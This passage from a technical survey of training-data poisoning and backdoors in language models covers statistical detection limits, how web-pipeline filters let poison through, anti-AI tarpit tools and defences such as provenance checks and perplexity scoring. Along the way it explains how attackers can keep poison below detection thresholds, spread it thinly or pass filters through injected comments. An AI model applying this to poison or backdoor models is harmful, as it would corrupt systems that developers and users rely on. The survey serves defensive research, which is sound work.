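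In the second case, the poison falls in a region that holds 0.01% of the clean data, and the defender knows which region it is. A clean dataset has about 100 examples there, with a standard deviation of 10. The poison adds 250, or 25 standard deviations, an increase that would practically never happen by chance. Here χ² is 9,999.

Detectability therefore depends as much on how unusual the poison is as on how much of it there is. In the extreme case, if the poison is gibberish that never appears in clean data, χ² is infinite and one document is enough to detect the contamination.

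But a large χ² does not guarantee detection. Suppose one poisoned example in 250, on average, contains a phrase that never occurs in clean data, and the rest are indistinguishable from clean examples. χ² is again infinite, yet about 37% of datasets with 250 poisoned examples will not contain the phrase.

### The attacker's allowance

When poison falls in a single region, k poisoned examples shift the count there by k√χ²/√n standard deviations. An attacker who accepts a fixed risk of detection can therefore add a number of examples proportional to √n. A test with an FPR of 5% reaches a TPR of 80% when the shift is about 2.5 standard deviations. The table shows roughly how many poisoned examples produce that shift.

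| Clean and poisoned examples | Poison blends into half of the data | Poison falls in a known 0.01% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,500 | 25 |
| 100 million | 25,000 | 250 |
| 10 billion | 250,000 | 2,500 |

When a dataset grows a hundredfold, the number of poisoned examples an attacker can hide grows tenfold, although their share of the data falls by a factor of ten. If an attack needs a nearly constant number of examples, it therefore becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. Blended into half of the data, 250 examples are on the edge of detection in a dataset of 10,000 and far too few to detect in a dataset of a million. Even in the rare region, 250 examples are only on the edge of detection in a corpus of 100 million.

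### Not knowing where to look

The second case assumed that the defender knew which region to check. Suppose instead that the defender divides the data into 10,000 regions of equal size and checks them all. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold for each region must rise from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 4.4. With a million examples, this raises the smallest detectable number of poisoned examples from about 25 to between 50 and 60, so 250 would still be obvious. But in a corpus of 100 million, 250 poisoned examples make a shift of only 2.5 standard deviations, and about 60 clean regions would show a shift that large by chance.

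The threshold rises slowly with the number of regions, roughly as the square root of its logarithm, so a defender can test many regions with little loss of sensitivity. Deciding which regions to test is harder, because the poison might share a phrase, a topic, a style or some combination of these. The defender also has to decide before looking at the data, since any 250 documents will have some feature in common that could be picked out afterwards. An attacker who can guess which regions will be tested can also spread the poison thinly over many of them.

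Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that backdoor detection is impossible without any knowledge of the adversary, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. They conclude that any detector that works must make assumptions about the attacker, stated or unstated. Their theorem does not rule out detectors that succeed against particular kinds of attack.

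### Adding up faint signals

A common assumption is that poisoned examples tend to score higher than clean ones on some measure of suspicion, even if no single score stands out. The defender can then test for a slight excess of high scores. In the standard model, clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by μ.

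The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how large μ must be, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found a practical test that reaches the limit. They write the poisoned share as ε = n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2s ln n), so β measures how rare the poison is and s how strong its signal is. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if s exceeds

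- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary, every test becomes no better than guessing. In a dataset of a million examples, 1,000 poisoned examples correspond to β = 1/2, 250 to β = 0.60, and about 32 to β = 3/4.

The first formula is the chi-square limit again. For two bell curves a distance μ apart, χ² is e^(μ²) − 1, and setting nε²χ² to about 1 gives s = β − 1/2. For rarer poison, with β above 3/4, most of χ² comes from scores so extreme that a dataset of this size probably contains none. The chi-square calculation then makes detection look easier than it is, and the second formula gives the true boundary.

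The test that reaches the boundary, higher criticism, goes back to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young researcher runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this to every significance level:

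1. Turn each score into a p-value, the chance that a clean example would score at least as high.
2. For a cut-off α, find the share of p-values at or below α. In clean data this should be close to α. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is √n(share − α)/√(α(1 − α)).
3. Repeat this for every cut-off up to some limit, often 1/2, and keep the largest excess.

The defender does not need to know β or s, and the alarm threshold rises little as the test tries more cut-offs. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which the threshold for an FPR of 5% was 3.17 with 1,000 p-values and 3.30 with 125,000. These figures come from a version of the test that ignores p-values below 1/n. In the original version, one extreme clean example can produce a very large result, and the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% is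 about 30, compared with 5 in the version that ignores those p-values.

For weak signals, the strongest evidence lies around 2μ, although poisoned scores are most common around μ. Few poisoned examples score as high as 2μ, but clean ones are so much rarer there than around μ that the excess is easier to notice. A test that uses only the highest score relies on scores that are too extreme, and for β below 3/4 it misses contamination that higher criticism can detect. Procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, have the same weakness. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails because the clean majority's contribution to the sum hides the signal.

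Real scores rarely follow two bell curves exactly. Cai and Wu extended the theory to a broad range of distributions for P and Q and showed that higher criticism still reaches the limit under mild conditions. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) instead derives the bell-curve boundary from the theory of very rare events. In each case, the defender must know how clean data score to compute correct p-values.

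### Detecting poison without finding it

Donoho and Jin tried their test, higher criticism, on a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by about 2. Over 100 repetitions, it separated the contaminated datasets well from the clean ones. A filter that flagged every example scoring above 3 in such a dataset would catch only about 159 of the poisoned examples, along with 1,350 clean ones, so about nine out of ten flags would be wrong. The defender could still be confident that the total number of flags was too high, because it would be more than four standard deviations above the number expected from clean data.

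Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give separate boundaries for detecting signals and for identifying them. In the notation above, identifying most of the poisoned examples requires s to exceed β. Below that, the best possible filter makes about as many errors as one that flags nothing. Identifying every poisoned example without a mistake requires s to exceed (1 + √(1 − β))². For 250 poisoned examples in a million, the boundaries are as follows.

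| Goal | Shift needed, in standard deviations | AUROC for single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the dataset contains poison | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Identify most of the poisoned examples | 4.1 | 0.998 |
| Identify all of them, with no false alarms | 8.6 | Almost exactly 1 |

These are limiting values for very large datasets. With a million examples, the shift would have to be nearer 2.7, an AUROC of about 0.97, for higher criticism to detect reliably that 250 are poisoned. Identifying which ones are poisoned takes a much larger shift. Between those two levels, a developer can have good reason to reject a batch of data but no way of cleaning it.

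### The clean distribution is an estimate

All these calculations treat P as known. In the first worked case, the poison changes the region's share of the dataset from 50% to 50.0125%, so an error of 0.0125 percentage points in the clean share would hide the poison or look like it. The second case is much more robust to such errors, since the poison raises the share from 0.01% to 0.035%. But the defender still has to estimate the 0.01%. With a reference set of 10,000 clean examples, about one would fall in the region, and the 25 standard deviations would shrink to roughly 2.5.

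The standard deviation also depends on whether documents are independent. Web pages come in groups, because one site may publish ten versions of the same article. If all the clean documents in the rare region came in groups of ten, the standard deviation of the count would be about 32 instead of 10, and 250 extra documents would shift the count by 8 standard deviations. Shihab and colleagues therefore count groups of related items, not individual ones, when they work out how much data an audit has.

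A wrong model of clean data can also make a result look far stronger than it is. For example, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene measurements from leukaemia patients. When they assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, the p-value was about 0.00005. When they instead shuffled the data to estimate how the test behaves without a signal, it was about 0.01, 200 times larger. The signal was still significant, but a defender who relied on the bell curve to test thousands of datasets would get many more false alarms than expected.

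Shihab and colleagues tested the theory in practice. They measured how well a score separated benchmark items that a model had seen from items it had not, then predicted how often an audit would detect different shares of seen items. The predictions matched the results well in six set-ups, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.98. But in all six, the seen and unseen items came from different collections, and a classifier could tell them apart from the text alone. Part of the apparent evidence of training could therefore have come from differences between the collections.

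The simple formula for how many items an audit needs was wrong in each of nine other set-ups that passed this check. It relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor at the small sample sizes it produces. Simulating the test gave safer estimates, but they were consistently too cautious.

### Whether a working attack must be detectable

The mathematical limit also restricts what poison can achieve, because training a model on a dataset, entering the trigger and checking for the planted behaviour is itself a test of the dataset. If the behaviour appears after 95% of poisoned training runs and 1% of clean ones, the total variation distance must be at least 0.94. In the first worked case it was at most 0.13, so 250 examples that blend into half of the data could raise the chance of any behaviour by at most 13 percentage points.

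Backdoor attacks can do more with a small amount of poison because their triggers are rare in clean data. The poison lies in a small region that the attacker knows and the defender does not, so the defender has to find that region to see the evidence in the dataset.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) bases a defence on the link between an attack's effect and its detectability. The defence averages predictions over training sets with random omissions and noise. It then uses a limit on the divergence between clean and poisoned versions of these sets to certify that no attack within a stated budget can change certain predictions.

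*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* introduced the Conformal Separability Test in January 2025, which uses the link to detect poisoning. The test builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of one. Conformal prediction scores how badly a labelled example fits a dataset. For a new image, it tries each possible label and computes a p-value, the share of examples that fit at least as badly as the image with that label. The labels with p-values above a threshold δ form the prediction set. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − δ.

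The test computes one prediction set from data known to be clean and another from the suspect data, and flags the image if the two sets share no label. If the two datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, the probability of a flag is at most 1 − (1 − δ)², or 9.75% when δ is 0.05.

The guarantee of detection follows almost directly from how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack is effective only if, on an image with the trigger, the set of labels from clean data excludes the attacker's label and the set from poisoned data contains only that label. These sets cannot overlap, so the test flags the image. Detection is not guaranteed for an attack that fools the classifier without meeting this definition. The theory also covers only classifiers with a finite list of labels, and only attacks that alter existing examples instead of adding new ones.

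The attack in the experiments was a small coloured patch on images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives results for δ = 0.05, measured on 500 images with the patch and 500 without.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success rate | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
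| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, the test misses fewer patched images when the attack is more effective, but the relationship is loose. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% on GTSRB, the attack worked 88% of the time, and the test still missed more than a quarter of the patched images. The poisoning rates also understate the amount of poison, because the experimenters chose new images to patch in each pass through the data. When they compared the clean CIFAR-10 data with itself, the test flagged 9.8% of patched images. No label fitted those images well, so a small part of the test's success comes from the patch looking odd.

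The test's greatest limitation is that it needs clean data. The reference set in these experiments was the same training set before poisoning, and a defender who has that can find the altered images by comparing the files. The two versions are also far from independent, so the 9.75% limit on false alarms does not apply. The paper presents the test as a way to protect a collection that was clean at some point, and does not establish how much clean data the test needs. A developer who scrapes a new corpus from the web has no earlier clean version. The defender must also run the test on an input that contains the trigger, because other inputs may not reveal the attack.

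### Keeping the test secret

An attacker who knows which test a defender uses can design poison to pass it. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*, demonstrate this with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. They drew a million values from a bell curve centred on zero and another million that were each either −15 or 15. The test gave a p-value of 0.99, meaning no sign of a difference. Half of the second sample lay below nearly all of the first and the other half lay above, so neither sample tended to be higher.

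Their remedy is to transform both samples with a secret function, which serves as the key, before testing them. Squaring, for instance, turns both −15 and 15 into 225, well above most of the squared values from the bell curve. Their experiments used nine random polynomials of degree up to four and combined the nine p-values. Each trial compared 50 clean values with 50 poisoned ones, each either −q or q, for q between 0.5 and 3. Over 1,000 trials for each q, the combined p-values stayed close to zero for the poisoned samples, while unpoisoned samples were not noticeably affected.

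Cheng and colleagues point out that the choice of functions matters. When q is very large, polynomials of odd degree still send the two values to opposite extremes, and the test fails as before. An attacker who can alternate between submitting data and querying the model may also learn which submissions passed. The defender again needs a sample known to be safe.

The task in these experiments was much easier than detecting a small contamination, because every value in the suspect sample was poison and a simple plot would have exposed it. A key prevents an attacker from exploiting what one particular test misses, but it adds no evidence to the data, so the 0.13 limit in the first worked case applies to secret tests as well as public ones.

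Secrecy can help the person who plants the poison even more. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a data owner poisons her own texts so that any language model trained on them will give a secret response to a secret prompt. To test a model, she gives it the prompt and counts how many tokens of the response appear among its top predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each response token has a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 by luck. If three tokens of a ten-token response appear there, the p-value is below one in 100 million. Someone without the prompt would not know what to test. Defenders have the same problem with an ordinary attacker's secret trigger, and cryptographic backdoors, discussed in a later section, make finding it as hard as breaking a code.

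## What the filters in data pipelines remove

The tests in the previous section need a sample of clean data, which developers who scrape the web seldom have. But these developers already run what they scrape through a series of filters that discard menus, spam, duplicates and badly written pages, so only a small part of it reaches the training corpus. Engineers designed these filters to improve the text, not to detect poison, but the filters may also remove some poison.

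### One page through five filters

Suppose the prankster now posts a comment praising nutmeg under a blogger's article on picnics instead of sending recipes to the company. A crawler copies the page into Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build training corpora.

The first step, text extraction, strips out a page's code, menus and lists of links and keeps what looks like the main text. Poison in an advertisement usually gets no further than this step. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. Comments, however, are part of the page itself, and when the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with poisoned ones, about 72% survived extraction.

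Language identification then drops pages that don't appear to be in the wanted language. It could stop a page of random characters, but English nonsense can pass because the filter relies on familiar words and letter patterns.

The next filters are rules about form, such as limits on length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. They can catch gibberish, keyword lists and a phrase pasted fifty times, but the nutmeg comment breaks none of them.

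Near-duplicate removal looks for documents that share most of their wording and keeps one copy. This defeats an attacker who puts the same page at a thousand addresses. But it can miss the same comment posted under a thousand different articles, because each article and its comment form a different document. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, this step removed no further poison.

Some pipelines finish with a quality classifier, a small model trained to tell good text from ordinary text. Spam tends to score low. A well-written false statement can score as high as a well-written true one, because the classifier has no record of what is true.

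Graf and colleagues measured how often injected comments survive the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages whose injected comment survived extraction, 28.8% passed the rules about form. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. Only 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, so an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. At that rate, inserting 250 poisoned documents takes roughly 190,000 attempts.

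Little of this protection comes from recognising poison. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, is in another language or is poorly written, and an attacker can check these things in advance. If we count only pages with comments, the 190,000 attempts fall to about 6,300. However, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account, and the simulation did not include websites' own defences against spam.

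Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that this destroys most poison that depends on exact characters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger string in 6.7%, but the harmful answers that accompanied the trigger survived in 70%, and claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65%. These results support a claim that *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had made without measuring it, that poison meant to change a model's beliefs would get past most filters.

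Claims of this kind also affect models, although later training removes much of the effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.001% of the tokens praised one company over a competitor. The model preferred the praised company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning both models on clean conversations reduced these figures to 53.6% and 51.3%.

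### Poison that websites already serve

Graf and colleagues simulated their comments. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied text and code that opponents of AI already serve to crawlers. They chose three tools:

- **Poison Fountain** generates technical documentation, news and source code with deliberate errors. Website owners can pass a crawler's requests to it, and it produces a new document each time.
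- **Nepenthes** is a tarpit, an endless maze of linked pages that wastes a crawler's time. It writes them with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to the words just before it. Short phrases look normal, but the text as a whole makes no sense.
- **Iocaine** is a tarpit whose pages contain titles, metadata and links, with no article text.

Poison Fountain appeared around the start of 2026. The stated aim on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It has no trigger and no particular target, so by the reasoning in the section on poison budgets, its effect should depend on its share of the training data.

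Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of them read a random sample of 322. They looked for library functions that don't exist, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had two branches swapped, so it would record an existing value as missing. One news item described a game played by a baseball team that doesn't exist. The readers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They found no defect in about a third of the documents, so even this service's output is partly harmless.

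### What survived

The researchers then ran these documents through reproductions of four public pipelines. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline produce text corpora from Common Crawl, while StarCoder2 produces a corpus of source code.

StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. They remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files and files with odd formatting, and the poisoned code has none of these faults. Almost all of it is also valid in its programming language. Among the audited files, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% of those that passed were defective, so filtering barely changed the share of defective files. If the filters reject a file, the odds that it is poisoned rise by a factor of only about 1.3. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, so an attacker would first have to upload the poison to one, but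 at least one tool already automates this.

Text fared very differently from one pipeline to the next. The table gives the share of documents that survived.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
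| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in the FineWeb corpus | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

A pipeline can remove most poisoned text because it removes most text of any kind, so a low survival rate doesn't show that it can detect poison. DCLM-baseline kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, a single document, but it also kept only 1.2% of pages that FineWeb had already accepted. With a pipeline this strict, an attacker still needs about a thousand times as much poisoned text to get the same amount through, but the poisoned share of the remaining data may be no lower than before filtering.

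One rule, which requires most of the "words" on a page to contain a letter, accounts for 97% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and genuine documentation fails the rule even more often than Poison Fountain text does. FineWeb kept 27 of the audited text documents, and 23 of those were defective. That proportion is higher than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering raised it.

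Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than random web pages did. Much of that difference arose because only 28% of the random pages were in English. Of the random pages that passed language identification, FineWeb kept 33% and C4 kept 47%.

The two tarpits failed for different reasons. The extraction tool in FineWeb found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages. Nepenthes text passed most of the general rules about form because its word patterns come from real prose, but each pipeline removed it at a later step.

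A third tarpit, a custom one written by a blogger, did much better, and 69% of its archived pages survived FineWeb. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied its page format, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time. FineWeb kept 91.9% of these pages, but only 16.4% when the paragraphs did not end in a full stop, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions. The same change cut C4's rate from 49.2% to 7.4%. The 49.2% would have been higher, but C4's list of blocked words rejected about half of the pages because they discussed sexual selection, a topic that came from the 19th-century scientific prose used to train the text generator.

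Learned classifiers were no better at distinguishing meaningful text from nonsense. The one in DCLM-baseline scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. Iocaine fails in that pipeline only because filters that run before the classifier remove its pages.

### A control with poison known to work

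Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on Poison Fountain's documents. The documents may be harmless, in which case filters do not need to remove them. They also differ from ordinary web pages in subject and style, which makes their survival rates hard to interpret.

For these reasons, the study's control matters more than its headline figures. The study used three published attacks that are known to change models, and paired every poisoned document with its clean original. One attack plants a backdoor in a film-review classifier, one makes a programming assistant suggest insecure code, and one uses poisoned preference data to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. If the filters responded to the poison itself, the poisoned versions should have passed less often than the originals.

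Poisoned and clean examples survived filtering about equally often. Every difference was within 6.4 percentage points, both for the complete pipelines and for a sequence of individual filters. The three text pipelines kept poisoned and clean film reviews at exactly the same rate. Only a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines omit, removed slightly more of the poisoned reviews. For the programming attack, poisoned examples survived at most 3.3 points less often than clean ones. For the chatbot attack, they survived between 5.9 points less often and 6.4 points more often.

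Poisoned text can pass filters more often than clean text because some attacks make a document look better. In the chatbot data, the attack replaces a short refusal with a fluent harmful answer, and length rules penalise short documents. One common set of quality rules, applied alone, accepted poisoned programming examples at a rate 8 to 10 percentage points higher than clean ones.

The control shows that the filters respond to the form of a document and hardly at all to the changes that poison it. It doesn't predict how many poisoned web pages would pass the filters, because these documents were reviews, code and chat answers.

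### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

Surviving a filter matters only if a crawler collects the page. Zhang and colleagues found eight web addresses that Reddit users had publicly described as serving this kind of content, and looked for them in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Three of the eight had stored output:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
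| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's tarpit | 179 | 55 |

The blogger's tarpit reuses a small set of pages at many addresses, so exact deduplication would remove most of what it contributes but almost none of the rest. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain also passed StarCoder2's filters.

To check a finished corpus, the researchers searched the parts of FineWeb from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of them was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents. The pipeline's 3% survival rate for archived Nepenthes pages would also predict about one. FineWeb's language filter had rated the surviving page's nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence.

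This proves that poisoned documents can get through, but fourteen is far fewer than the 250 used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 also all taught the same behaviour, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are unrelated to each other. The tools' own developers ran all three sources. Commercial crawlers may have collected more poisoned documents, but their operators do not publish what they store.

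### Checking what a document claims

A filter that compares claims with known facts could catch errors that rules about form cannot. The best-known example comes from a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues, who poisoned The Pile, a widely used training corpus, with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in a field with misinformation, then tried smaller amounts.

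The smallest poisoned share was 0.001% of all training tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost US$5 to generate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed them.

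The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data determines the attack's effect, which is plausible for an attack without a trigger.

Their defence uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program finds medical terms in a passage and checks whether the graph supports the stated relationship between them. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. These figures imply that about 80% of the flags were correct. That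 share would be lower if misinformation were rarer, because of the base-rate problem.

This filter screens a model's output rather than its training data, so it can stop some harmful answers but leaves the model poisoned. The same comparison could in principle screen training documents, but the 91.9% does not measure how well that would work on the varied text of a web crawl.

A fact-checker's results can only be as good as its reference. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on a medical knowledge graph with 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. A language model breaks an answer into single claims, each with a subject, a relationship and an object. The checker then matches the subject and object to concepts in the graph, finds the shortest path between them and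 scores how well the links along that path fit the claim.

The checker's scores correlated at 0.70 with clinicians' judgements, better than any other automatic measure compared. The claim that clinicians marked as the worst in an answer was among the checker's five lowest-scoring claims 84% of the time. But if a term has no match in the graph, the checker labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. Removing a random fifth of the graph's concepts or adding false links made the results worse.

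A data filter can't use the graph to distinguish a real discovery made last month from an invented one, because both are missing from it. If the filter keeps claims it can't verify, an attacker can write about things the graph doesn't cover, but if it removes them, the model learns nothing that isn't already in the graph.

Software has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect invented names in code by checking names against a list from half of The Stack, a large code corpus. The method wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half. Flagging only functions missing from a language's standard library would not help much either, because such names were about as common in genuine Python code as in Poison Fountain's.

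A language model could serve as a more flexible checker, but those that Zhang and colleagues tried were unreliable. They gave six models the same instructions as the human readers, and agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57. GPT-5.4-mini estimated that 64.6% of the documents were defective, close to the human figure of 68.0%, but it was often wrong about which ones. The models were better at spotting false facts and invented functions than at spotting broken logic, which requires following the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so a stronger one might do much better. But running it on billions of pages would cost far more than applying a rule about punctuation.

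Even a perfect fact-checker would miss some poison, such as a true statement that carries a trigger.

### Checking where a document came from

Provenance checks establish who published a document, when, and whether anyone has changed it since. They became a practical concern in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues showed how easily somebody could tamper with large image datasets. The makers of these datasets distributed lists of web addresses and left users to download the images. Some of the domains had since expired, and anyone who bought one could put a different image at the old address. Zhang and colleagues recount that an attacker could have spent about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is 40,000 images in a dataset of 400 million.

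Content hashes prevent this attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the dataset's maker publishes a hash with each web address, users can reject any file that no longer matches. This check also rejects images that a website has resized for harmless reasons. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one the maker hashed, so poison that was already in the file passes the check.

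A fixed snapshot, such as one of Common Crawl's monthly archives, gives the same protection to a whole collection. Nobody can alter the stored pages later, and investigators can return to them. Zhang and colleagues could trace the FineWeb page to its source because its timestamp matched the archived capture to the second. But the snapshot also preserved the Nepenthes page for every developer who used it.

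Hashes are less useful for blacklisting known poison. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, and each defect the human readers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents, so a search for a known error would find only the document it came from.

Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive snapshots of the same page and treating new text from users as riskier. They also propose filtering comments separately and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. With filters like these, the developer could keep the blogger's picnic article and drop the nutmeg comment. They did not test these ideas, and the filters would also remove many honest comments.

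Using only trusted domains is simpler, but it leaves much less text. Wikipedia, for example, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Trusted sources can also contain errors. PubMed, the main database of medical research, includes papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

Provenance is easier to establish for small, specialised datasets. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that developers of medical models document where their data came from and how they filtered it. For hospital notes, these records would include the source computer system and the period covered. A hospital's security staff would check the records before using the model. This makes it harder to add data from an unknown source unnoticed, but a poisoned note from a hospital listed in the records would still pass.

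On the open web, a developer could block addresses known to serve poison. All three sources that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had appeared in public Reddit posts. But any website owner can pass Poison Fountain's output to crawlers from the site's own address, and a blocklist will miss sites whose owners don't announce it.

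## Scoring training examples one at a time

A developer who cannot trust a document's source can still score its content for signs of poison. But each score depends on an assumption about what poison looks like, and if that assumption is wrong, the poison can rank as the least suspicious data in the collection.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens x₁ to x_L,

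perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over all L tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

To use this as a filter, the defender computes each example's perplexity with a reference model not trained on the suspect data and flags the highest values. The filter easily catches long stretches of gibberish, like those in the documents of Souly and colleagues. It is much worse at detecting one odd word in a long text, because perplexity is an average over tokens. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity from 20 to 59 in a text of 10 tokens, but only to 20.2 in a text of 1,000.

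### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) locates out-of-place words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the text's perplexity falls. The suspicion score for word i is p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word.

Suppose each word in the sentence "Keep the potato salad trombone cold" is one token, and a model gives ordinary words a probability of 1 in 20, "trombone" 1 in a million, and "cold" only 1 in 200 when it follows "trombone".

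| Text | Perplexity | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the potato salad trombone cold | 178 | |
| Keep the potato salad cold | 20 | 158 |
| Keep the salad trombone cold | 276 | −98 |

Deleting "trombone" makes the sentence much more predictable, while deleting "potato" makes it less predictable because "trombone" then makes up a larger part of the average.

Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to clean the inputs of classifiers that might already contain a backdoor. Across five attacks, their method reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. The same perplexity calculation can screen training data. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses it to score a whole text, treating a large change in perplexity as a sign of poison.

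Rare words cause false alarms. In one film review, an inserted trigger word scored 86.88, while the word "soccer" in a clean review scored 86.90. On average, the method removed 0.63 words from each clean review. These removals did little harm to the classifiers, but a filter that discards a whole training example for one odd word would lose clean reviews that mention unusual names or subjects.

The method also depends on the trigger being one or two out-of-place words. When the trigger was a whole sentence inserted into film reviews, the attack's success rate against one classifier fell only from 100% to about 76%. *RAP* (2021) explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that their method would work poorly against triggers that add no text, such as a particular sentence structure or the choice of one synonym over another.

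### Training loss

Perplexity under a reference model shows whether a text is unusual, but a poisoned example may pair a normal question with a wrong answer. Training loss can expose this mismatch because it measures how badly the model being trained predicts each answer from its question, using the same average of log-probabilities as perplexity. A wrong answer should be harder to predict and so have a higher loss.

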